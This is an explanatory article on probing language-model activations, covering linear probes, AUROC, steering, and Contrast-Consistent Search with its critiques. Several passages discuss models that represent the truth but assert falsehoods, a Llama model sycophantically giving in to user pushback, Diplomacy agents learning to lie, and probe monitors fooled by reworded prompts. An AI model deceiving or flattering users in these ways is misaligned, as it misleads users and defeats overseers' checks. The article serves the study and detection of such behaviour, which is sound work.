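# Probing language models for what they know: contrast pairs, truth directions and tests of what alignment training changes

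## What a probe is and what its score means

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input, without changing the network itself. If the classifier can tell from those numbers alone whether a film review is favourable, the network's internal state carries information about that property. Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to 2015 studies of word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear version for the layers inside deep networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Safety researchers have since used probes for the harder task of finding out whether a language model represents a statement as false while its output asserts it.

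### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In between lies a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, i.e. a list of numbers, and every layer then adds something to the vector at each position in the sequence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step roughly as

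new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

where the attention module brings in information from other token positions and the MLP, a small network of its own, works on each position separately. An activation is the vector that results at one layer for one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, it has 4,096 entries, and a prompt of twenty tokens passing through the model's 32 layers produces 640 such vectors. The researcher has to choose among them. Because attention gathers information from earlier tokens, the activation at the last token can carry information about the whole prompt, and many studies use that one. Others average over several positions, as Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, does with the last eight.

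Developers train these models in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through fine-tuning on example answers, optimisation towards the answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

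### Why output and representation can part

Neither learning to predict text nor training on human approval directly optimizes a model for truth. A model that learns to predict human text will also predict the misconceptions in it. In training on human approval, raters who cannot check an answer will reward one that looks right. A prompt can also tell the model to lie, or contain a series of wrong answers that the model then continues. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that training can nevertheless produce internal representations related to truth, since truth is useful for many tasks. Latent knowledge is information that a model represents but may not express in its answers.

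A truthful model avoids false statements, while an honest model states what it represents as true. If a model represents Sydney as the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney", it is honest but wrong. If it represents Canberra as the capital but answers "Sydney" because the user seems to expect that, it is neither honest nor truthful. Researchers can measure truthfulness by comparing answers with an encyclopedia, but to measure honesty they need some access to what the model represents, and a probe is one way to get it.

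Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the general problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and chooses its actions using a model that predicts what the security camera will show. Some actions could tamper with the camera so that the picture still shows a diamond after a thief has taken it. The model must represent the tampering in some form to predict the picture correctly, but a person watching the picture can't tell that it happened. One remedy is to train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions about the diamond, using cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. A "direct translator", which converts what the prediction model represents into human terms, would pass this training, but so would a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only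 when the camera deceives people, and nobody can supply reliable labels for those cases.

### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe gives an activation x a score:

score = w · x + b

Here w is a vector with one weight for each entry of the activation x, w · x is the sum of the entries after each is multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. The probe assigns the example to one class if the score is positive and to the other if it is negative. The vector w gives a direction in activation space, and the score depends only on how far the activation lies along that direction.

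Logistic regression is the most common way to find w and b. It converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b to make the labels of the examples as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The alternative, which needs no optimisation, is to subtract the mean activation of one class from that of the other. The difference is w, and b puts the boundary halfway between the two means.

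We can work the second method by hand. Suppose activations had two entries instead of 4,096, and take four invented film reviews. The two favourable reviews have activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and the two unfavourable ones have (1, 2) and (1, 4). The class means are (4, 2) and (1, 3), and subtracting the second from the first gives w = (3, −1). At the midpoint between the means, (2.5, 2.5), w · x equals 5, so b = −5. A fifth review, E, has the activation (4, 5) and no label yet.

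| Review | Activation | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | favourable | 9 − 1 − 5 = 3 |
| B | (5, 3) | favourable | 15 − 3 − 5 = 7 |
| C | (1, 2) | unfavourable | 3 − 2 − 5 = −4 |
| D | (1, 4) | unfavourable | 3 − 4 − 5 = −6 |
| E | (4, 5) | none | 12 − 5 − 5 = 2 |

The probe classifies E as favourable. It would give (5, 8) the same score, because the step from E to (5, 8) is (1, 3), which is perpendicular to w.

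Both methods can find a usable direction and still disagree about it. The difference of means ignores how the points of each class scatter around their mean, whereas logistic regression will tilt its direction to separate examples near the boundary. Both also need labels. (Burns and colleagues do without them, by using contrast pairs, inputs that are identical except for the answer they contain.)

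### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly. It depends on where the boundary lies and on how common each class is. For example, if nine reviews in ten are unfavourable, a classifier that labels every review "unfavourable" reaches 90%. AUROC, which some papers shorten to AUC, depends on neither. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and a value below 0.5 means that positive examples tend to score lower than negative ones.

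Suppose that review E is unfavourable. The probe has then classified four of five reviews correctly, an accuracy of 80%. But both favourable reviews, with scores of 3 and 7, score higher than all three unfavourable ones, so the AUROC over the five is 1. The direction separates the two groups, so the error comes from where the threshold was set. This happens in practice. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests and set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test set. In another set, the same threshold caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts, depending on the model.

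Either measure is meaningful only on examples the probe has not seen. Tsatsos's training set had 450 prompts, and a linear probe with 4,096 weights can generally separate 450 points perfectly under any labelling, even a random one. The choice of layer can also inflate a score. A researcher who tries every layer and reports the best result on the test set has in effect fitted the choice of layer to the test set. To avoid this, *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to act or abstain, selects layers using only the training data.

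### Whether the information can be decoded

People may take a high score on new examples as evidence for three increasingly strong claims, that a probe can decode the property from the activations, that the model uses it, and that the model believes it. Even the first takes some work to establish, because the probe itself learns during training. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied how much of a score comes from the probe. They used ELMo, an early language model, and part-of-speech tags such as noun and verb. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag.

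A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The two are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but they differ in what Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task. Selectivity is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other, which suggests that the more complex probe could achieve much of its accuracy by memorizing. This is the main argument for linear probes. However, they miss information that a model encodes in a more complicated form, so a low score does not show that the information is absent.

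Control tasks of this kind suit properties of single words. Truth is a property of whole sentences, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build control tasks for such properties. The usual substitute is to shuffle the labels among the examples and fit the probe again. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), on a task with two equally likely answers, probes fitted to shuffled labels scored between 0.498 and 0.502, while probes fitted to the real labels scored at least 0.9997. But shuffling also breaks any link between the labels and the wording of the examples, so it cannot reveal whether a probe has only learned to spot certain words.

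A text-only baseline is a simple classifier trained on the words of the input, with no access to the model, whose accuracy is compared with the probe's. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for probes that detect malicious requests. The probes exceeded 98% accuracy on data like their training data, while classifiers that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%. Wang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the malicious prompts into harmless ones of the same form, e.g. "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of the rewritten prompts as malicious, with accuracy between 8% and 37%.

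Better test material can give the opposite result. XSTest, a set of prompts that Tsatsos used, pairs questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?", so that the alarming words occur in both classes. On XSTest, the best text-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.728, while the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931. On a second set, from other authors, the probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The result also depends on the property being probed. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) reports 0.83 from words and 0.97 from activations for sentiment, where word counts misclassify phrases like "not bad". For toxicity, words alone gave 0.904.

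A model computes its activations from the text, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could match any probe. Comparing a probe with this baseline therefore makes sense only if the classifier is simple. The comparison then measures how much the model has already worked out by the probed layer.

### Whether the model uses it

An activation can contain information that has no effect on the output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with small networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences with roughly 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well as probes on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from pretrained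 word vectors. When the networks had to learn their word vectors from scratch, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%, still above chance.

To test for use, a researcher has to change the activation and watch the output. This is steering. One form adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs:

x′ = x + αw

The number α sets the strength. Another form removes the direction:

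x′ = x − (w · x / w · w) w

For review E, w · x is 7 and w · w is 10, so the removal subtracts 0.7 × (3, −1) and leaves (1.9, 5.7). After this removal, every activation scores exactly −5, so the score no longer distinguishes between reviews. If the model's answers also change, that is evidence that the direction influences them. For this reason, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) treats reading a representation and controlling it as separate experiments.

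A probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to how much a direction affects the model's output. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied a Llama model that gives in when a user pushes back. Their probes detected giving in on facts and giving in on opinions almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.92. Steering with difference-of-means directions changed how often the model gave in by 22 percentage points on facts and 59 on opinions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that the relation between a concept and its parent category could often be decoded from Qwen3 14B along directions that barely affected the model's predictions.

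Barez and colleagues warn that when steering leaves the output unchanged, the model may still be using the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. One method therefore fits a probe, removes its direction, and repeats. A changed output is also hard to interpret, since steering may disturb other properties. These problems don't matter for some uses. For example, a monitor that only has to raise an alarm can rely on decodable information whether or not the model uses it.

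### Whether the model believes it

Even if a probe separates true from false statements, beats the text-only baseline, and steering along its direction changes the model's answers, the direction might not track what the model represents as true. It might instead track what most people would say, or which answer a rater would approve. Wherever people are right, these match the truth, so the probe gets the same score. This is another form of the human simulator described by Christiano and colleagues, and adding more easy, well-labelled statements would not rule it out. It would help to test the probe on statements for which these possibilities predict different answers.

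A disagreement between a probe and the model's output does not settle what the model believes. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several kinds of disagreement. In what it calls confabulation, the model answers confidently while the probe is close to undecided. In another kind, the probe and the output are each more accurate on a different group of questions. The paper uses the word "deception", in quotation marks, only when both are confident but the probe is right and the output is wrong. It treats even this as necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another. The comparison is also uneven, because the probe has usually been trained on many labelled examples of the task, while the model often answers without having seen any.

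## Burns et al. 2022: finding answers without labels

Researchers cannot use labels to train a probe on questions that nobody can answer, and those are the questions for which latent knowledge would matter most. Instead of labels, Burns and colleagues used the logical constraint that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be correct answers to a clear question. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), searches for a direction in activation space that gives the two answers to each question opposite scores. It uses neither labels nor the model's own answers.

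### From a question to a contrast pair

The researcher starts with a set of unlabelled questions and writes two inputs for each, one ending in each possible answer. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The answer words vary by task, so if the question is whether a film review's sentiment is positive or negative, one input ends in "positive" and the other in "negative". One input in every pair is correct, but the researcher does not need to know which.

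The model then processes both inputs, and the researcher records the activation at the last token of each. These two activations differ in at least two respects. One follows "Yes" and the other "No", and one follows a correct answer and the other an incorrect one. The difference in wording is the same in every pair and usually large, so a naive search would find that. CCS therefore computes the mean activation of all the "Yes" inputs and subtracts it from each of them, then does the same for the "No" inputs with their own mean. (Burns and colleagues also rescaled the activations, which they consider less important.)

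Suppose each activation had only two entries, the first depending on the answer word and the second on whether the answer is correct. For two invented questions, the mean activation is (5, 0) with the answer "Yes" and (−5, 0) with the answer "No".

| Input | Activation | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are cats reptiles? Yes | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
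| Are cats reptiles? No | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

Subtracting the mean leaves only the entry for correctness. This works so cleanly because each answer is correct half of the time. If "Yes" were correct for both questions, both "Yes" inputs would have the activation (5, 1). Their mean would also be (5, 1), so the subtraction would leave only zeros. If "Yes" were correct for nine of ten questions, the second entry would be 0.2 for nine of the "Yes" inputs and −1.8 for the tenth, so most of the data would lie close to zero.

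Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in all their datasets, which requires some knowledge of the answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* argues that the method may therefore not be truly unsupervised, and reports that imbalanced training data can make it fail. Real datasets are often imbalanced. For example, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) note in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that someone who wants a model to identify malicious code will mostly have harmless examples to train on.

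The subtraction also relies on correctness being the most prominent difference left once the answer word is gone. Laurito and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, call this an implicit assumption of CCS, and it does not always hold. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, examined COPA, a dataset of questions about which of two sentences is the more plausible cause or effect of an event. In Llama-2-7b, the strongest contrast between the two answers was whether the sentence described something pleasant or unpleasant, such as "His guests were gracious" against "His guests went hungry". That direction picked the right answer about as often as guessing would, while the second strongest reached 70% accuracy.

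### The two losses

The probe has the same form as logistic regression, and CCS treats its output as the probability that the input is true. Call this number p+ for the "Yes" input and p− for the "No" input. Since there are no labels to fit, CCS adjusts w and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = (p+ − (1 − p−))²

confidence loss = min(p+, p−)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The confidence loss is zero when at least one of the probabilities is 0, so it pushes the probe to give one of the two answers a low probability.

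| p+ | p− | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

With the consistency loss alone, a probe could reach zero loss by assigning 0.5 to every input, without distinguishing anything. The confidence loss adds a penalty of 0.25 for this. If the confidence loss were used alone, a probe could reach zero loss by assigning 0 to every input, which means rejecting both answers to every question. The consistency loss adds a penalty of 1 in that case.

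Another useless probe has zero total loss. It assigns 0 to every "Yes" input and 1 to every "No" input, so it only separates the inputs by their answer word. Subtracting each set's mean prevents this. Afterwards, w · x averages zero over both the "Yes" inputs and the "No" inputs, so both sets have the same average score, b, and a linear probe can't score every input in one set higher than every input in the other.

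The confidence loss does more than exclude the answer 0.5. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on five datasets where CCS works well, with accuracies from 87% to 100%. Average accuracy was still between 81% and 100% when they removed the consistency loss, but fell to between 60% and 70% when they removed the confidence loss. It stayed low even when they ruled out the constant 0.5 by other means. They attribute this to the confidence loss drawing the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. If the activations hardly vary along a direction, both probabilities will be near 0.5 and add up to about 1, whatever the direction represents.

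Neither loss refers to truth. Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for any yes-or-no feature of the questions there is a probe that satisfies both losses.

### Which side is true

To answer a question, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability that "Yes" is correct:

p = ½ (p+ + (1 − p−))

For p+ = 0.9 and p− = 0.2, the result is 0.85. Swapping the two values gives 0.15, but the loss is the same, as the first and last rows of the table show. A probe that gives high values to incorrect answers can therefore fit the data as well as one that gives high values to correct answers. CCS sorts the questions into two groups without determining which group has the answer "Yes".

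Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy on each test set under both assignments and reported the higher one, which uses one bit of information from the test labels. With random guesses on 400 test questions, the better assignment would be right only about 52% of the time on average. But random directions in a model's activations can do much better. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) scored untrained, randomly initialized CCS probes the same way, and they averaged 75% on some easy datasets. He concluded that researchers should compare CCS with random probes rather than with 50%. Burns agreed in a reply, but pointed out that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors, and doubted that random directions would do so well for most models and datasets.

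In Appendix A, Burns et al. propose a way to tell, without labels, which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. Suppose the probe puts "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy" in different groups. Then one must be true and the other false. Their conjunction, "Paris is in France and Paris is in Italy", must be false, so the group the probe puts it in is the false one. The disjunction, with "or" in place of "and", must be true, so its group gives a second check.

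This works only if the model represents the truth of compound sentences along the same direction that the probe found for simple ones. Burns and colleagues offered the idea only in principle. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. However, *CCS on compound sentences* reports that probes trained on simple sentences were unlikely to keep their performance on compound ones in Llama 2 70B, though they transferred somewhat better in Llama 3 70B. Later comparisons have mostly kept the shortcut; Canavan and colleagues, for instance, choose whichever sign gives the higher AUROC.

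### Accuracy on the models of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six models available in 2022, all much weaker than current ones. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have an encoder, which processes the input, and a separate decoder, which generates the output. RoBERTa and DeBERTa have only an encoder. Only GPT-J is built like later chat assistants, with a single stack of layers that processes and generates text from left to right.

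The ten datasets covered the sentiment of reviews, the topic of news articles and encyclopedia entries, whether one text implies or answers another, the endings of short stories, causes and effects, everyday physical tasks, and yes-no questions about a passage. In many of these, a "true" input is a text paired with its correct label rather than a true claim about the world. Each dataset supplied 1,000 examples, except COPA, which supplied 500. The researchers trained CCS on 60% of the examples and tested it on the other 40%. Because the wording of a question can affect the result, they wrote each dataset in about nine prompt formats and averaged the results. They fitted every probe ten times from random starting points and kept the one with the lowest loss, a choice that requires no labels.

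Burns et al. compared CCS with two other methods. Zero-shot answering takes whichever of the two answers the model's output assigns the higher probability, with no worked examples in the prompt. Models often favour one answer word regardless of the question, so the calibrated version shifts the threshold until each answer accounts for half of the predictions. Calibration raised average zero-shot accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. Logistic regression, trained on the same activations as CCS but with the correct labels, served as a ceiling.

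| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The means leave out T0, whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. (It reached 90.5% with zero-shot answers and 77.6% with CCS.)

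The four-point lead of CCS over zero-shot answers is well above the sampling error, which Burns and colleagues put at no more than 0.8 points. But T5 alone accounts for more than half of that lead, and CCS did worse than zero-shot on RoBERTa. CCS was less sensitive to prompt wording, with an average standard deviation in accuracy of 3.2 points across prompts, against 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot.

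Logistic regression, trained with labels on the same activations, was 12.5 percentage points more accurate than CCS, so the activations contained a good deal of linearly decodable information that CCS did not find. In GPT-J the gap was more than 16 points.

CCS has given mixed results on newer models. Schouten and Bloem ran it on Llama-2-7b from 30 random starting points per dataset. When they probed at the answer word, accuracy was 99% to 100% for statements comparing numbers, translating Spanish words or placing cities in countries. On RTE, which asks whether one text implies another, the average was 54%. On SNLI, a similar dataset, the average was 71%, but individual runs ranged from 49% to 90%.

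In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, compared CCS with a newer method on Llama 3 base models. The newer method searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another. CCS scored 67% and the newer method 77% at checking solutions to maths problems, 63% and 91% at checking answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and 53% and 68% at judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. The CCS figures are the best over all layers and both signs, so if anything they favour CCS. Canavan and colleagues then tested a range of unsupervised methods on data with distracting features, imbalanced labels or questions without a definite answer, and none was reliable on any of the three.

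### Transfer and clustering

A probe that does well on one dataset may have picked up something peculiar to it, such as which answer word tends to be correct. To test this, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each dataset and applied the probe to all the others, including ones with different answer words. For most datasets, accuracy was close to that of a probe trained on the dataset itself. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews transferred particularly well, with an average accuracy of 71.8%, 0.6 points higher than without transfer. Burns and colleagues suggest that correct and incorrect answers may differ more clearly in the activations when the task is easy.

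This is good evidence that the result is not a quirk of a single dataset. But the test was lenient in two ways. The researchers subtracted the means of each new dataset separately, so the probe benefited from unlabelled examples of the new task. They also took the better of the two signs on each test set, so a direction that pointed towards truth in one dataset and towards falsehood in another would still have counted as a success.

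Burns et al. also found much the same information without the two losses, using Contrastive Representation Clustering. This method subtracts the means from the activations, takes the difference between the two activations in each pair, and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, called the top principal component. In the cat example, the differences are (0, 2) for the question about mammals and (0, −2) for the one about reptiles, so the top principal component is the direction for correctness. The sign of the difference along it divides the questions into two groups.

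This variant reached an average of 70.1%. Another variant looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, by minimising the variance within the clusters relative to the total variance. It reached 70.2%. Both are about one point below CCS. Farquhar and colleagues observe that such results suggest the contrast pairs account for much of the accuracy and the consistency loss may matter little.

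The similarity is less surprising in view of how variance behaves. If s+ and s− are the scores of the two inputs along some direction, then

Var(s+ − s−) = Var(s+) + Var(s−) − 2 Cov(s+, s−)

The difference between the two scores has high variance when each score is spread out, which resembles confidence in CCS, and when one score tends to be high where the other is low, which resembles consistency. The top principal component therefore captures roughly the same properties as CCS, but it can also be the wrong direction if that direction has high variance overall. When Schouten and Bloem probed the full stop after a statement about a city, the top principal component was right 51% of the time and CCS 98%.

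Roger tested whether the truth direction CCS finds is unique. He trained a CCS probe, then a second one whose direction had to be perpendicular to the first, and continued in this way for 20 rounds. Average accuracy fell only slightly. In UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered the next probe's accuracy from 92% to 91%. But when he removed the difference between the mean activations of true and false inputs, which requires labels to compute, the accuracy of both CCS and logistic regression dropped to about 50%.

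So CCS finds one of many directions that separate the two groups, and that direction doesn't contain all the linearly available information. Burns replied that he had never claimed the direction was unique. He considers the 20 probes equivalent for his purposes if they sort the questions in nearly the same way. That seems right for answering questions, but the lack of a unique direction matters more for steering, because removing the CCS direction leaves most of the information in place.

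Roger also found that the probabilities were often unreliable on new questions. A probe that assigned 0.4 to every input would have a loss of 0.2, and trained CCS probes sometimes did worse than this on test data. They often assigned both answers to a question a probability near 1, or both a probability near 0. Accuracy remained high because CCS averages the probability of "Yes" with one minus the probability of "No", and this average still tended to fall on the correct side of 0.5. One should therefore read a CCS output of 0.95 as a prediction of "Yes", not as a 95% probability.

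### When the output is misleading or useless

Burns and colleagues tested whether CCS still works when a model's answers are wrong. Before each prompt, they put questions with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon or that life expectancy in the United States is ten years, hoping that the models would then give wrong answers too.

The absurd prefix had little effect on most of the models. In UnifiedQA, however, it lowered calibrated zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the most striking result in the paper, because the probe stayed accurate while the model's output became less accurate, but it rests on a single model. Zero-shot accuracy rose slightly with the prefix in GPT-J and RoBERTa. In DeBERTa, CCS lost more accuracy than zero-shot, falling from 78.5% to 75.4% while zero-shot fell by less than a point.

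It is also unclear how the prefix affected UnifiedQA. Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had similar effects, so the drop may have come from the unusual form of the prompt and not from the falsehoods in it. For film reviews, UnifiedQA's most probable tokens without the prefix were "positive" and "negative". With the prefix, tokens irrelevant to the review ranked higher, and many of these were numbers, like several answers in the prefix. Burns and colleagues take this as some evidence that the model imitates the false text. But it fits at least as well with the prefix making the model worse at producing the required kind of answer. In that case, the experiment usefully shows that CCS can withstand a confusing prompt, but not that it can find the truth when a model gives a false answer.

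The accuracy of CCS depended heavily on which part of the network the activations came from. The figures for CCS in UnifiedQA come from the encoder. With activations from the decoder, which lies closer to the output, the prefix lowered the accuracy of CCS from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as large a drop as for the zero-shot answers. The encoder, which processes the question, kept the information about the correct answer, but the probe recovered less of it from the decoder. Roger saw a related effect in GPT-J. Adding "That's right!" after the answer greatly reduced the accuracy of CCS at the last layer, though not that of logistic regression, and CCS did better when he probed eight layers earlier. He suspects that the last layer mainly holds what the model needs to predict the next token.

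In another experiment, Burns and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words. They gave it Amazon reviews with no word masked and placed the answer word in the middle of the input instead of at the end, so there was little reason to expect the output at the last token to reflect whether the answer was correct. Predictions based on that output were right in 71.6% of cases, and CCS was right in 93.7%. This rules out the simplest deflationary explanation, that CCS only recovers the answer the model was about to give. Because this was a sentiment task, it remains unclear whether the probe tracks truth or whether the word "positive" fits the review.

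### Conditions for success

CCS can succeed only if some direction in the activations separates true from false inputs. Burns and colleagues derive two conditions from this. The model must be able to evaluate whether an input is true, and it must actually do so while processing that input. They say it is unclear when these conditions hold. A capable model may not evaluate whether a sentence is true if doing so does not help it predict the text that follows. Logistic regression trained on labels can check for a suitable direction, since a high score shows that one exists, but this check works only for questions people can already answer.

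Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on a model that deceives, a limitation they acknowledge, because they knew of no existing setup for such a test. They give the example of agents trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players benefit from lying to one another. Such an agent might learn to lie undetectably while still representing internally that it is lying. They suggest that detecting such lies would be a good stress test for CCS, and expect that the method may need changes to ensure it recovers whether an input is true rather than what the model says about it. Other researchers have since trained models to answer falsely, which makes part of that test possible.

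## Farquhar et al. 2023: why consistency does not single out knowledge

CCS looks for a feature that takes opposite values for the two answers to a question. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to show this pattern. If so, searching for it should lead to what the model knows. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind dispute this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They prove that every yes-or-no property of the questions can fit the pattern perfectly, and report experiments in which CCS finds a property other than the intended one.

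### Two theorems

Let h be any function that assigns each question q either 1 or 0. It could be 1 when the correct answer is "Yes", but it could equally be 1 when the question has an even number of letters. The first theorem is that a probe with the outputs

p+ = h(q) and p− = 1 − h(q)

has zero CCS loss and answers every question with h(q). The proof is to substitute these values into the two losses and into the formula for the final answer:

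consistency loss = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

p = ½ (h + (1 − (1 − h))) = h

The confidence loss is zero because either h or 1 − h is always 0. In the following example, h is 1 if the question is about cats.

| Question | Correct answer | p+ | p− | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
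| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is Paris in Italy? | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The probe is right half of the time, and no probe could have a lower loss.

A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so one might hope that the problem disappears for realistic probes. The second theorem rules this out. Take any probe p, call its answers f(q), and choose any other set of answers g(q). Then there is a probe p′ that has the same loss as p and gives the answers g:

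p′ = p ⊕ (f ⊕ g), where a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a

If a and b are each 0 or 1, a ⊕ b is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are equal. The new probe therefore keeps both outputs of p where f and g agree, and subtracts each output from 1 where they disagree. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No" but leaves the consistency loss at 0.01.

The original confidence loss would change from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason for this asymmetry and replace the loss with min(p+, p−, 1 − p+, 1 − p−)², which is 0.01 in both cases. The second theorem holds for this corrected loss, which they also use in their experiments.

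Labelled training also has many equally good solutions, but they all give the same answers to the training questions, whereas equally good solutions under the CCS loss can disagree about every one of them. So if CCS finds the truth, the loss alone can't explain why.

Neither theorem establishes which probe will result from training. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes in the proofs might not be linear. Requiring linearity rules out little on the training questions, since a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred pairs. It matters more for new questions, where the probe can only follow a property that the activations contain. The result of training depends on the model, the prompt and the optimisation, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no robust argument that any of these favours knowledge.

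### "Banana" and "Shed"

Most of the experiments use Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model from 2022. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA) of the differences within each pair, and with k-means, which sorts those differences into two clusters. Neither method uses a consistency loss. They ran every method with 50 random seeds and reported all the results, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept the lowest-loss probe of ten.

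The first experiment used three unsupervised methods to tell positive from negative film reviews. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, with the same word on both inputs of a contrast pair. All three methods had identified the sentiment well with ordinary prompts, but with the added words their accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and k-means instead separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews, and so did many of the CCS probes, with 100% accuracy.

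The consistency loss requires opposite outputs for the two inputs in a pair, but CCS can still find an added word that both inputs share if the model represents a combination of that word and the answer word. Suppose an activation has three entries. The first is 1 for the answer "positive" and −1 for "negative", the second is 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and the third is the product of the first two.

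| End of the input | Activation | After subtracting the means |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| negative. Banana | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| positive. Shed | (1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) |
| negative. Shed | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |

A probe that reads the second entry gives both inputs of a pair the same score, so the consistency loss penalises the probe. The third entry has opposite signs within every pair. A probe that reads it labels every "Banana" review "positive" and every "Shed" review "negative". This is the probe from the first theorem, with h equal to 1 for "Banana".

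Researchers disagreed about whether language models really represent such arbitrary combinations. The researcher Samuel Marks doubted that they do, but his own experiments supported the claim. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, by Laurito and colleagues, cites those results and gives the same explanation for why distractors remain after the subtraction.

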